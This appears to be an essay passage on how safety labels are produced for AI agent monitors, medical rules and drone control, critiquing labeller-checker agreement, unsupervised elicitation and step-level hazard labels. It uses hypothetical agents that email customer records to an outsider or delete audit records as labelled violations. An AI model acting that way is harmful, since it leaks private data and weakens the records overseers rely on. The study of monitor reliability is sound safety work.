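One medical rule flags a patient whose eye, speech and movement scores add up to 8 or less. The eye score runs from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible combinations. The rule flags 51 of them, and a panel of doctors could review the complete list in an afternoon. If somebody proposed raising the threshold to 9, the doctors could discuss the 18 combinations that would change.

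When a written rule sets the labels, the developer can change the threshold by editing one number and rerunning the program. If doctors labelled 10,000 patients by instinct, nobody would know what threshold they had used, or whether they had all used the same one. Changing it would mean asking them to look at the patients again.

A rule can also make it easier to find the cause of a bad decision. Mallard's design links every instruction to the condition that triggered it and the manoeuvre it belongs to, which a label containing only "turn left" does not. Developers can therefore trace a dangerous instruction back to the part of the program that produced it.

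Reviewing rules one case at a time can still miss problems that appear when several cases interact. Kent and colleagues note that rule-based controllers generally treat a standard manoeuvre as safe in a familiar situation. In complicated traffic, solving one conflict can create a worse one further along, so Mallard simulates the result instead of relying on the rule alone.

Models can now write and test rules too. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to monitor AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as email and databases. Before each step, the monitor decides whether the agent should continue, ask for clarification or stop. When the monitor keeps raising the same kind of false alarm during training, it writes a rule explaining when such a step is harmless. The rule is adopted only if it classes as harmless at least half of a small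 sample of those false alarms and none of up to five similar violations. If the rule classes a violation as harmless, the monitor can rewrite the rule once.

The procedure is sensible, but five violations are a weak test. A rule that wrongly excused 30% of violations would still pass about 17% of the time. The same model also writes the rule and judges which cases it covers, so it could misread the rule in the same way both times.

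### AI models as annotators

Most datasets about AI agents record only whether a whole task went wrong, but a monitor needs a label for every step. Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the log of each unsafe task and mark the first visible sign of danger, the step that broke the rules, and the last step at which stopping would prevent the harm.

Suppose an agent looks up customer records, attaches them to an email addressed to an outsider and sends it. If attaching the records is the first sign of a violation and sending them is the violation itself, the labels for the three steps are, in order, "continue", "ask" and "stop".

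A separate model then receives the same history and the proposed label, but not the first model's reasoning, and accepts, revises or rejects the label. Its instructions list typical mistakes, such as treating a refusal as a violation or assuming that an agent may use a tool just because it is available. A program also checks that every quotation appears in the record. This process avoids some of the carelessness that affects human annotators and makes labelling about 22,000 steps affordable.

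Gu and colleagues' main evidence that the labels are valid comes from a comparison with existing benchmarks, not from human reviewers. For 14 monitors, they compared how often each raised an alarm in time, according to the new labels, with how often it raised one at all on tasks labelled unsafe in existing benchmarks. The two measures ranked the monitors almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991.

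This would reveal harm steps that were marked too early, because correct alarms would then count as late, but not harm steps that were marked too late. If the model had marked the last step of every task, every alarm would count as in time and the two measures would match perfectly. Late labels are the more dangerous mistake, because they train a monitor to raise alarms too late.

Other developers involve people more. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to suggest the first hazardous step in each task, then had two people review each suggestion independently and resolve their disagreements. On three benchmarks, the reviewers chose the same step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases and came within one step of each other in 89.6% to 95.1%. Resolving disagreements changed 4.8% to 8.9% of the labels.

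These figures are good, but they may overstate how reliable the labels are. If both reviewers started from GPT-5.1's suggestion, they may have agreed partly because neither made the effort to change it. This is plausible because busy controllers at Shannon accepted more of the advice they received.

Moving a hazard label by one step can also make a big difference to the measured results. On the benchmark where the reviewers agreed least, DreamGuard intervened before the hazard in only 34.8% of unsafe tasks. Some of those interventions would no longer count as early if the labelled hazard moved one step earlier.

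In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) had two language models label 9,203 steps as "execute", "ask" or "refuse", using a written list of 14 patterns. "Ask" covers a payment with no amount, for example, and "refuse" covers deleting audit records. The researchers settled the models' disagreements themselves and checked the entire test set, where they report 92% human agreement. If both models gave a training step the same wrong label, that label would have stayed in the data.

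The fine-tuned model matched 91.0% of the test labels, while the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched 72.7%. On an email service that was absent from training, the gap shrank to only nine of 198 steps (85.4% against 80.8%). Some of the larger gap probably comes from learning this dataset's particular labelling conventions.

Chen and colleagues also handle differences in values well. They added a short user profile to some examples, so that the same action could be labelled "ask" for a cautious user and "execute" for one who had already approved such work. When they removed these examples from training, accuracy on test cases with profiles fell from 87.5% to 74.3%, while accuracy on other test cases fell by less than two points. The profile states the user's priorities in the prompt, where anyone can read and change them, instead of leaving them implicit in the annotator's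 choice.

### Labels from the model's own knowledge

A pretrained model may already know the right answers without reliably giving them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to bring out this knowledge with no outside labels at all. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together well, using the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

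The sum is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the example xᵢ and the rest of the labelled set. The sum alone could reward giving every example the same label, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to a maths problem correct. The constant α sets the weight given to predictability.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it recover from a bad start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

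The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels:

| Task | Benchmark's correct labels | Human preference labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which author is male | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

Training on the model's own labels worked almost as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on human labels when the task was to choose between two answers. But the lead over human labels was only 2.5 points. Each human training label came from one person, whereas each test label was the majority vote of four, so training on several votes per example might have closed the gap.

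In the authorship task, the correct answers come from what the bloggers said about themselves. Five annotators produced perfectly consistent labels, but these were right for only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a reward model, without human labels, for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the tests with independent answers.

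The method can't find a criterion that doesn't follow from what the model learned in training. It did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The same problem may arise with a hospital's view of how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Medical knowledge doesn't determine that view, so somebody has to state it, as Chen and colleagues did in their user profiles.

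*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. This condition is plausible for common misconceptions, which people discuss all over the internet, but much less so for delivery drones over Frisco.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on less convenient data. They replaced the search with a cheaper procedure in which the model repeatedly relabels the data using its previous answers, which earlier work had found about as accurate. They also tried methods that read the model's internal activations, and methods that train on easy labelled questions in the hope of improving answers to hard ones. Their datasets had three kinds of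 difficulty:

- something more noticeable than the truth, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the answers
- very unbalanced training data, such as computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe
- questions with no correct answer, such as political opinions mixed in with maths problems

No method handled any of these reliably. Most methods sorted one set of public statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true. Combining methods helped only partly.

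Safety-critical data could easily have all three problems. Emergencies are rare, some cases depend on values, and it may be easier for a model to sort patients by how frightened they sound than by how ill they are. I would want a set of trustworthy answers from the same hospital or airspace before relying on a model's own labels.

### When two models agree

A second model is useful as a checker only if it doesn't share the first model's mistakes. Suppose a model labels 10% of steps wrongly, and a checker accepts every correct label and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 92% of all labels, made up of the 90% that are correct and 2% that are wrong.

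Now suppose both models share a false belief that causes half of the errors. The checker accepts all of those errors and a fifth of the rest, so it accepts wrong labels on 6% of steps. Its overall acceptance rate rises from 92% to 96%, which makes the labels look more reliable even though it accepts three times as many wrong ones.

Models can agree because they were trained on similar text, or because one was trained on the other's answers. This is a particular risk for Gu and colleagues' extra training data, because GPT-5.6 wrote the specifications, generated the tasks and reviewed the results. The data contains 512 unsafe tasks, each paired with a nearly identical safe one. If GPT-5.6 is wrong about when an agent needs a patient's consent, it could write that error into a task and then approve it. The final benchmarks don't include these tasks, which at least prevents the same error from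 counting as correct in the test.

Hiding the first model's reasoning from the checker prevents copying, but both models can still make the same mistake. A checker with different information is more likely to catch it. If two models wrongly recommend that a drone hold its speed, a third model that reads the same prompt may recommend the same thing, but a simulation can show that the drone would pass too close to another.
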